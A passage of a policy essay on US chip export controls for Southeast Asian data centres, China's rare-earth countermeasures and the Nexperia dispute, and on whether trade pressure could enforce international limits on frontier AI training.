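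The company could stay under the limit by renting the developer only 750 chips, which have a combined TPP of about 11.9 million. Moving 500 of the 1,000 chips to its second site would not be enough, because the limit applies across data centres that are networked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster. If the customer were a Chinese online shop that used the chips only to recommend products, the company would not need the licence, because the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems.

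To sell the company 2,000 more H100s, the seller would need a licence even if the company gave up its Chinese customer, because the chips would be going to Malaysia. An American-owned data centre there could buy the same chips without that licence, but its owner would need a licence to rent 1,000 of them to the Chinese developer.

The rule also covers later changes of use. If the Malaysian company buys chips for a local bank and later rents them to a large Chinese customer, it has to apply for a licence itself, even if it was not part of the original sale. The de minimis rule does not exempt it, because BIS counts the controlled chips even when they are inside a foreign-made server.

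One weakness is that BIS adds together only linked data centres. The Chinese developer might rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected companies, 3,500 in all, and each supplier would be under the limit. Training one large model across five separate sites would be slow and difficult, but running a finished model would work much better because each site could answer different users' requests on its own.

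The new rule is legally harder to apply to chips that were already in use. BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power was outside its rules, so companies had good reason to think their existing contracts were lawful. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. For those deployments, the threat to stop future chip supplies may matter more than any penalty for past conduct, which makes it similar to the threat to close a foreign bank's correspondent account.

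The company would still probably comply if it thought BIS would notice a violation. Suppose the Chinese contract earns it $20 million, dropping the customer would bring an expected $5 million in Chinese legal penalties, and losing access to American chips would cost it $500 million. Complying would cost it $25 million, so it should comply if it thinks the chance of losing access to the chips is above 5%.

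### BIS's capacity to check

BIS alone has trouble making even a 5% chance believable. In 2025 it had roughly 600 staff and a budget of $191 million to control American technology of every kind worldwide. CNAS reported that year that one BIS officer was responsible for checks across Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for 2026, but BIS will need time to build up experienced inspectors abroad.

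Even when inspections take place, they can miss diverted servers. According to the Super Micro indictment, the Southeast Asian buyer's associates set up dummy servers to deceive auditors after the real machines had gone to China. An inspector who only counts cases and copies serial numbers may therefore miss the substitution.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly about the delay before BIS listed the company.

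A shortage of inspectors cannot explain all of that delay. BIS's listings of Megaspeed and six connected firms were its first since October 2025. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the administration had held off listing more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid angering Beijing. A company's risk of punishment therefore depends on whether Washington wants to punish it as well as on whether BIS catches it.

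Local officials can do much that BIS cannot. Malaysia's government approves data centre projects and knows where they are, while a BIS officer generally needs local cooperation to get inside one. Malaysia began requiring permits to export or tranship American AI chips in July 2025, when Washington was considering chip restrictions on the country. The day after BIS listed Megaspeed, the Malaysian trade ministry said it had told its investment agency to warn data centres not to host or serve the seven firms. One of them, Speedmatrix, had reportedly run chips for Alibaba.

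The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers from both parties promoted after the Nvidia scandal, would require exported chips to have a built-in way to verify their location. This would make it harder to pass off a warehouse of dummy servers as a working data centre, but it would not reveal that a customer in Hangzhou was remotely using a chip still in Johor.

### Reactions in Southeast Asia and China

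Malaysia complied publicly but tried to limit its commitment. On 18 November Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centres should follow the American rule. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that he also said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, and asked for shipping manifests before accusing anyone. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he wanted Washington to clarify how the rule treated services to third parties.

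Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position on 1 December. He told parliament that Malaysia would let Washington require American companies to send the chips they made in Malaysia only to the United States. It would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The November rule does not require Malaysian-made chips to be sent to the United States, so Anwar may have been describing wider trade talks. He could also accept much of the rule without changing his position, because it restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips but does not forbid them to invest.

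Malaysia has a lot to lose by offending either the United States or China. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the national total. Across all industries, American investors contributed about 60 billion ringgit and Chinese investors about 38 billion, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*.

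Lenders can enforce the rule by refusing a loan long before BIS inspects a data centre. Mustaffa quotes a Johor property consultant who said that projects dependent on Chinese customers might struggle to get funding. A former project manager in Shanghai thought that up to half the data centre capacity that companies had signed up for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess, and some of the capacity may have been speculative, because operators had reserved cheap electricity before they had customers. Data centres that mainly serve social media or shopping sites face less risk.

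Singapore defended its reputation as much as its industry. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that its ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the measure. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson had said the day before that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to break other countries' laws. Singapore had charged the three men in the server case with fraud 21 months earlier, which makes the statement more credible. But it charged them for lying to a supplier, which breaks Singaporean law even when breaking an American export rule does not.

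China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted. One possibility is Decree 835. If Beijing formally identified the rule as improper, a Chinese developer could sue a Malaysian data centre that dropped it as a customer, and officials could ban the data centre's owner from doing business in China. A Malaysian company with no Chinese assets could largely ignore these measures unless it had a Chinese parent or Chinese lenders.

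### Washington's own sales to China

The United States repeatedly changed its own policy on selling Nvidia's chips to China while asking other countries to keep them from China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China. Three months later it let them resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue.

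On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The same day, the Justice Department announced the Texas smuggling case, which involved H200s. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Chips going from Taiwan to China had to pass through the United States, which collected a 25% tariff on them. Ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, received approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

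BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Information later reported that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October.

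By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which was restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. The $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts would buy only about 80,000 at an assumed $30,000 each, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the chips were still unsold. On 17 November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped the shipments and had no current plans for more.

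These reversals weakened Washington's security argument to other governments. Several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s under the licences. A Malaysian data centre now needs American permission to serve such a company once the computing power reaches a set threshold. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so each company had roughly 13 times that threshold. The payments to the US government also made the policy look commercial. So did Trump's shareholding in Nvidia, worth between $11 million and $55 million according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026), although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

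The November rule has a reasonable defence. The H200 was an older model by 2026, while Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's newest chips abroad without American officials knowing. Requiring a licence for both buying and renting lets Washington decide which companies get which chips, and even a government that permits some sales has reason to prevent deals it doesn't know about.

That argument justifies licensing better than threatening other countries with import restrictions. It also does little to help companies plan for the long term. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, and between April 2025 and January 2026 Washington changed its policy on Nvidia's sales to China three times. A Malaysian company that turned Alibaba away in February 2027 could find a few months later that Nvidia was again shipping H200s to Alibaba in China with Washington's approval.

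## The subsidiary rule and China's rare-earth controls, 2025 to 2026

Chinese pressure explains some of Washington's chip policy changes. China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength in the heat of a car motor or a missile. China used its control of this supply twice in 2025, first by slowing its own exports and then by claiming authority over goods that foreign companies made abroad, as the United States does with chips.

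### The licences of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced large new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. Officials approved applications slowly. According to Chinese customs figures, magnet exports in May fell to 1,238 tonnes, 74% less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week that month for lack of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. By early May the European price of dysprosium had roughly tripled to $850 a kilogram, and terbium had risen from $965 to $3,000, according to the price-reporting agency Argus.

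In June the two governments agreed in London that China would speed up the licences. In early July BIS lifted the restrictions it had imposed in May on selling chip-design software to China. When Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal on magnets. By August Chinese magnet exports had recovered to 6,146 tonnes, higher than in the same month a year earlier.

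These were ordinary export controls on goods leaving China. Beijing did not yet claim authority over a magnet that a Japanese company made from Chinese metal.

### The 50% rule

The Entity List covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed them too. A listed Chinese company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying through it until BIS found and listed it.

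The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. The rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), automatically extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, directly or through other companies. OFAC had long used the same threshold for its SDN list.

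BIS illustrated the rule with a chain of four companies. Companies A and B are on the Entity List. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%, which together make 50%, so C is restricted. C owns 50% of Company D. A and B's combined indirect stake in D is only 25%, but D is restricted too, because BIS counts C's whole stake once C is restricted. If B cut its stake in C to 14%, the listed owners would hold 49%, and neither C nor D would be restricted automatically. A supplier would still have to investigate, because BIS treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign.

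C is also subject to the licence requirements of its most restricted owner. In BIS's example, exports to A need a licence for all items under US jurisdiction, and applications are likely to be refused, while exports to B need one only for more sensitive goods. A's requirements apply to C, and would apply even if A held 15% and B held 35%. If an Entity List version of the FDPR applies to one of C's owners, it also applies to C. A German sensor made on specified American equipment could therefore need a US licence to be shipped to an unlisted joint venture.

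The rule made sellers responsible for finding out who owned their customers, and BIS could penalise a seller that made an honest mistake. BIS later estimated that suspending the rule for a year would spare companies only 245 licence applications. That figure is a poor measure of how much trade the rule affected, because a seller that expects a refusal will often drop the customer without applying.

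### China's version of the American rules

China replied ten days later, on 9 October 2025. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025) required foreign companies to get the ministry's permission before exporting certain goods from one foreign country to another. The law firm Jones Day (2025) described the notice as a Chinese version of the de minimis rule and the FDPR, and noted that China had also adopted a 50% rule.

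| | United States | China, Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Content threshold | 25% controlled US content for most destinations, 10% for a few, none for some sensitive content | 0.1% of the item's value in listed Chinese rare earths |
| Technology test | Specified US technology or software, or a plant with a major component made from it | Chinese technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets |
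| Foreign-made goods covered | Varies by rule, and can be any item | Listed magnets, parts containing them, and metals used to coat chips; the technology test also covers some raw metals and oxides |
| Destination | Varies by rule | Anywhere outside China |
| Subsidiaries of listed buyers | Restricted at 50% ownership | Restricted at 50% ownership |

China's content threshold was 250 times lower than the main American one, but it applied to a much shorter list of goods. *China tightens export controls on rare earths*, a note by the law firm CMS, explains that the technology test depends on whether the technology is Chinese, so a magnet made abroad using a Chinese process could need a licence.

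Suppose a Japanese company makes a $20,000 motor to move wafers inside a chipmaking machine, and the motor's magnets contain 30 grams of Chinese dysprosium. At $850 a kilogram, the dysprosium is worth $25.50, or about 0.13% of the motor's value, so the company would have needed a Chinese licence to send the motor to a machine maker in the Netherlands. Before April 2025, when dysprosium was about $280 a kilogram, the same amount would have been worth $8.40, or 0.04% of the motor's value, which is below the threshold. China's earlier licensing had raised the price of dysprosium and so brought more foreign goods under the new rule.

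If the Dutch company put 20 of these motors into a $60 million machine, the dysprosium would be worth $510, far below the 0.1% threshold of $60,000. The company could therefore probably export the finished machine without a Chinese licence. But it would first have to get the motors, and it would need a licence to send a spare motor to a chip factory in Arizona. If the factory made logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better, Chinese officials would decide on the licence case by case. They would refuse it in principle if the buyer was a foreign military.

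Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cited a person familiar with ASML who said the company was preparing for disruption and lobbying Dutch and American allies for alternatives. China's commerce ministry said that the controls were limited in scope and that it would make licensing easier.

The notice required each seller to give the next buyer a declaration of the Chinese rare-earth content and the duty to get a licence, so that China could trace the metal. Suppliers had sent Bosch similar warnings about Huawei. China could check few of these declarations abroad, but a company caught ignoring them would have risked losing its supply of Chinese metal.

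### Nexperia

The Affiliates Rule also covered Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes basic chips for car lights, airbags and brakes. Nexperia was not on the Entity List itself, but it was wholly owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had listed in December 2024. Wingtech had bought Nexperia in 2018 for $3.6 billion. Nexperia called the new restrictions "too broad and too heavy-handed" (van Gerven, 2025, *Nexperia hit by expanded US restrictions*).

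American officials had already told the Dutch government that Nexperia would have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to avoid trade restrictions, according to a court filing cited by the Associated Press (2025). On 30 September, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The order let the minister block or reverse decisions that could harm the company, but it did not transfer ownership. In October the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam, suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares with an administrator.

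The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) said that the minister had acted because Zhang was improperly moving money, assets and technology abroad, and that the court had decided independently. American pressure still mattered, because the government was also seeking an exemption from the Affiliates Rule for Nexperia. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's later summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, described signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". The American threat may therefore have contributed to the conduct that the Dutch intervened to stop.

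On 4 October China stopped Nexperia's Chinese factories from exporting finished chips. Nexperia made its wafers in Germany and Britain, but about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan that assembled and tested the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico. China needed no extraterritorial rule to do this, because the plant was on Chinese territory.

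China eased the ban in November as part of its truce with Washington, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. But Nexperia did not recover. Its Chinese unit accused the Dutch headquarters of cutting off its wafer supply, then found other suppliers and restarted the Dongguan plant. The Dutch side added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

A year later the two halves were fighting in court. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others for setting up a rival supply chain. On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech said the ruling had no legal effect in China, where a Dongguan court had frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. The officials appointed by the Dutch court argue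 that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several major countries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). BIS had by then suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, but a company that expects the rule to return still has a reason to reduce its Chinese ownership.

### The truce

Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods the day after China published Notice 61. On 30 October 2025 he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and the two agreed to suspend their newest measures.

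On 7 November 2025, China suspended six of its October notices, including Notice 61, until 10 November 2026. Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls* reports that two days later China suspended a ban in principle on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 November 2026. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025. The law firm Paul, Weiss understood the whole rule to be suspended, so subsidiaries with no Chinese owner also benefited.

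Both governments kept the controls that had the most effect. China still required licences for the seven rare earths it had controlled in April, and still banned dual-use exports to the American military, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The United States kept the Entity List and its chip controls. China suspended the part of Notice 61 covering foreign-made goods before it was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, so nobody knows whether a Japanese motor maker would have asked Beijing for a licence. The factory closures and price rises of 2025 show how much foreign companies depended on Chinese exports, but they are not evidence that those companies would obey Chinese law abroad.

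### November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security had set the Affiliates Rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but on 9 November it extended the rule's suspension to 10 January 2027. China announced the same extension for the suspension of its rare-earth controls that day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also extended a suspension of penalties on 11 American entities, citing trade talks held in September, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026).

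Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that on 24 November China extended its suspension of some export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027. The two presidents had by then met three times that year and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). In early December both sides' rules were still suspended, and without another extension they would take effect again in January.

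### Imitation and mutual dependence

The similarities between the two sets of rules support the view that extraterritorial controls lead other states to copy them. China used a content threshold, a technology test and a 50% ownership rule, all of which the United States had used first. But the Chinese design cannot have originated with the Affiliates Rule, because Beijing had already given itself the legal power to control re-exports in October 2024. The rule more likely influenced when China acted.

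China could use the copied rules as leverage because it also controlled a chokepoint, the supply of magnets. The European blocking statute and China's own blocking order mainly put pressure on companies caught between two governments. Withholding magnets put pressure on American carmakers, who could complain to the White House.

The case for mutual dependence is strongest for the summer of 2025, when BIS lifted its software restrictions within weeks of China's promise to release more magnets. The November truce is harder to interpret because it also covered tariffs and farm purchases, so Notice 61 may have been only one of several reasons for suspending the Affiliates Rule. Each side also gave up relatively little, since the American rule had been in force for six weeks and the most ambitious part of the Chinese rule had not taken effect.

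The administration went further than the text of the truce required by also holding back new additions to the Entity List. But ten days after the truce was extended, BIS introduced its licensing rule for AI chips in Southeast Asia. China threatened countermeasures but still extended its own suspension of restrictions on gallium and germanium five days later. Mutual dependence therefore seems to have deterred the two governments from their broadest measures but not from narrower ones.

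That restraint could weaken as each country reduces its dependence on the other. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. China is spending heavily on its own chipmaking machines. If American carmakers could get enough magnets outside China, Beijing would lose much of its power to stop Washington from bringing back the Affiliates Rule.

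## Could the same pressure hold states and firms to limits on AI?

US chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), an executive at the American AI developer Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. His colleague Clark (2025) had asked a House committee in June for stronger controls to protect America's strategic advantage. AI restraint has a different purpose, which is to stop everyone, including American developers, from building systems above some limit.

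The difference matters to any state that the United States asks for help. Under the November 2026 chip rule, a Malaysian data centre may have to turn away a Chinese customer so that American companies stay ahead. Malaysia loses the business and gains little from an American lead. If a limit applied to everyone, the data centre would also have to refuse an American company's training run that exceeded it, and Malaysians would be protected too if the danger were real. China has no reason to preserve an American lead, but a common limit would also hold back American models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that these are about seven months ahead of China's.

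Keeping a lead in AI and limiting AI also require different things of Washington. A government that wants a lead can build unlimited data centres at home and sell older chips to its rival. A government that wants limits would have to count the chips in Texas as carefully as those in Johor. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that President Trump delayed an order on advanced AI releases because he did not want to threaten the US lead over China. Other governments therefore have reason to suspect that Washington would drop a limit once it began to hold American companies back.

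By early December 2026 there was no agreed limit on AI, though there were signs of what governments might one day enforce. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. American companies had also reached a voluntary accord, which the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued would need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

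### What the proposals would withhold

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects human extinction if anyone uses current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

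Under Article VI of the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to any country outside the treaty. Sales of other fairly modern chips to those countries would need authorisation. Members could usually sell AI chips to one another, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the commentary suggests that members could stop this too.

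The MIRI Technical Governance Team also recommends import bans on AI services from non-member countries. The treaty would bar members' citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere, much as the October 2022 US rule barred US persons from helping advanced Chinese chip factories. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted uses.

A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's council could then call for sanctions or require the state to give up its hardware. Article XII also allows members to sabotage or bomb a dangerous project, but outside emergencies they would first try measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and could act only by consensus, so it could punish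 states such as Malaysia or France, but either superpower could block a decision against itself.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition to put pressure on the superpowers. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. As a country went further with dangerous research, members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have more than a quarter of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

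An American bill would have the United States restrict itself first. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, companies could not build or upgrade AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. The Commerce secretary would also have to ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work, to any country without comparable laws. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents this ban as a way to stop a global race. Foreign countries would have to match rules on electricity bills and union jobs, so even a government that feared superintelligence might not qualify for the exports.

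*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, combines chip controls with deterrence. It would keep chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, away from terrorists and other rogue actors. To deter a great power from trying to dominate through AI, it relies on rivals' threats to sabotage the project.

| Proposal | What it would withhold | From whom | Limit on those applying the pressure |
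|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and, without authorisation, other advanced chips | Countries outside the treaty | The same training limits |
| Middle-powers agreement | AI hardware and software, access to members' AI markets and eventually all trade | Non-members, including superpowers | The same verification rules |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Chips and computers for AI data centres or large-scale AI | Countries without comparable laws | No new American AI data centres until Congress acts |
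| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Chips and model weights | Rogue actors | No treaty limit, only fear of sabotage |

### The chokepoint and the chance of detection

The supply of AI chips is at least as concentrated as dollar clearing. It depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which dominate production of the fast memory the chips need. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if the coalition enforcing the limits included China, the United States and their close allies, no outsider could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. If China stayed outside, the coalition would have much less control over supply, because Huawei and SMIC already make AI processors and China is trying to replace each foreign supplier. The MATCH Act is meant to make that replacement harder.

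The lower a coalition sets the limit, the harder cheating is to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, 1,000 would take about 12 days and 100 about four months, so a state could break the treaty with a cluster that nobody found. If the limit were a thousand times higher, 1,000 H100s would need about 32 years to reach it, so a cheat would have to build a larger cluster, which would be much easier to detect.

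Finding the building would not show whether its chips were being used to answer customers' questions, which the treaty allows, or to train a forbidden model. The draft therefore calls for inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. Chips that can securely report their own use might need another two to five years of development. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that independent auditors can check limits on frontier development. Their confidence is easier to accept for a company that admits auditors than for a government running a secret project. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case show that even an inspection can fail.

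The pressure would work best on companies that need American goods or dollars. A commercial data centre operator needs new chips every few years and usually a bank loan, so it would probably comply as quickly as TSMC did over Huawei. A Chinese state laboratory using Huawei processors and paying in yuan would have much less to lose. American developers depend on TSMC and ASML, but Taiwan relies on American weapons and ASML on American parts, so the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could not easily use those companies against Washington.

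### What a state would risk for a training run

The inequality for firms can also describe a government's choice. A government refuses to host a forbidden training run if *p* × *L* is greater than *B* + *H*, where *B* is now the expected gain from the run and *H* is what the government would lose at home by refusing it.

The figures in this example are invented. A foreign company wants to train a model above the limit in a state's largest data centre. The project would bring the state $8 billion, and cancelling it would cost the government another $2 billion in compensation and political trouble, so complying with the limit would cost $10 billion in total. If the state allows the project, it expects a 60% chance of sanctions, which would cost it $200 billion in lost chips, trade and access to dollars. The expected penalty is therefore $120 billion, so the state cancels the project. It would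 do so at any chance of sanctions above 5%.

Suppose instead that the state controls the project and sees a 10% chance that the model will give it a lasting military and economic lead worth $5 trillion. This adds $500 billion to *B*. The state would go ahead even if sanctions were certain.

The state might also fear losing control of the model. If it puts the chance of that at 5% and the cost at $10 trillion, the expected loss is $500 billion. That cancels the value of the prize, so the state complies again. But this fear is a reason to comply only if stopping the run would prevent the disaster. If the state expects a rival to train a similar model anyway, it faces much the same danger either way.

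| What the state believes | Expected penalty | *B* + *H* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run is ordinary business | $120 billion | $10 billion | It refuses the run |
| The run could win a lasting lead | $120 billion | $510 billion | It goes ahead |
| The run could win a lead or cause a disaster that refusing would prevent | $120 billion | $10 billion | It refuses the run |
| The same, but a rival will run the risk anyway | $120 billion | $510 billion | It goes ahead |

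The result depends mainly on how much the state stands to gain. At a 60% chance of sanctions, it goes ahead if it thinks its chance of winning the lead is above 2.2%. Doubling *L* to $400 billion raises that figure only to 4.6%. No earlier target of American sanctions had so much to gain by disobeying. Total gave up one gas project, and even the teapots were only buying cheaper oil. The middle-powers proposal acknowledges that even complete economic isolation might not stop superpowers if they came to believe that superintelligence was within reach.

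Assurance that rivals are also complying could therefore matter more than a larger penalty. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) draws on experience of international work against money laundering to argue that each side will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other is doing so too. Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or a sudden rise in computing power, and slow particular kinds of work if those signs appear. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim would be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

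### Models, methods and chips already in circulation

Export controls cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft treaty's limit and openly released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that members could not stop people from using these models. They would instead ban training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations. By their figures, 16 H100s could do that much work in about ten weeks, so a determined group could break this rule with hardware the treaty leaves unmonitored.

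Researchers have also been making training more efficient, cutting the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After four years at that pace, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²², which 16 H100s could perform in nine days. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, even if states accept a treaty and its inspections.

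The treaty's drafters know this, so they would restrict research as well as chips. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work, few enough for governments to interview and watch. But a person can memorize a new training method and take it across a border. Trade pressure is poorly suited to stopping that, except by threatening the countries and companies that employ the researchers.

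Countries outside the treaty would also keep the chips they had when it began. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects these stocks to lose value as chips fail and become obsolete, but better methods would let the remaining chips do more. Suppose a country starts with 100,000 H100s and loses a quarter of those remaining each year. After four years it has about 32,000, but if methods improve threefold each year, these can do the work of 2.6 million at the start. The country would have to lose two-thirds of its chips every year to keep its effective computing power from growing. Pressure on hardware could therefore delay further AI progress in a country with a large stock, but would not keep that country below a fixed level of ability unless research slowed too.

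### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

No foreign government could be sure that Washington would apply a limit to its own companies. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export law to make an American developer, Anthropic, withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Trump had just created a voluntary framework for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before their release, and Axios reported that his order explicitly barred mandatory licensing. On 12 June, ten days after he signed it, Commerce told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models.

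US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The directive covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company did so the same day, although it disagreed with the order and said the government had not specified its security concerns.

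In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable's release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable for Americans as well, and used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. On 26 June Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

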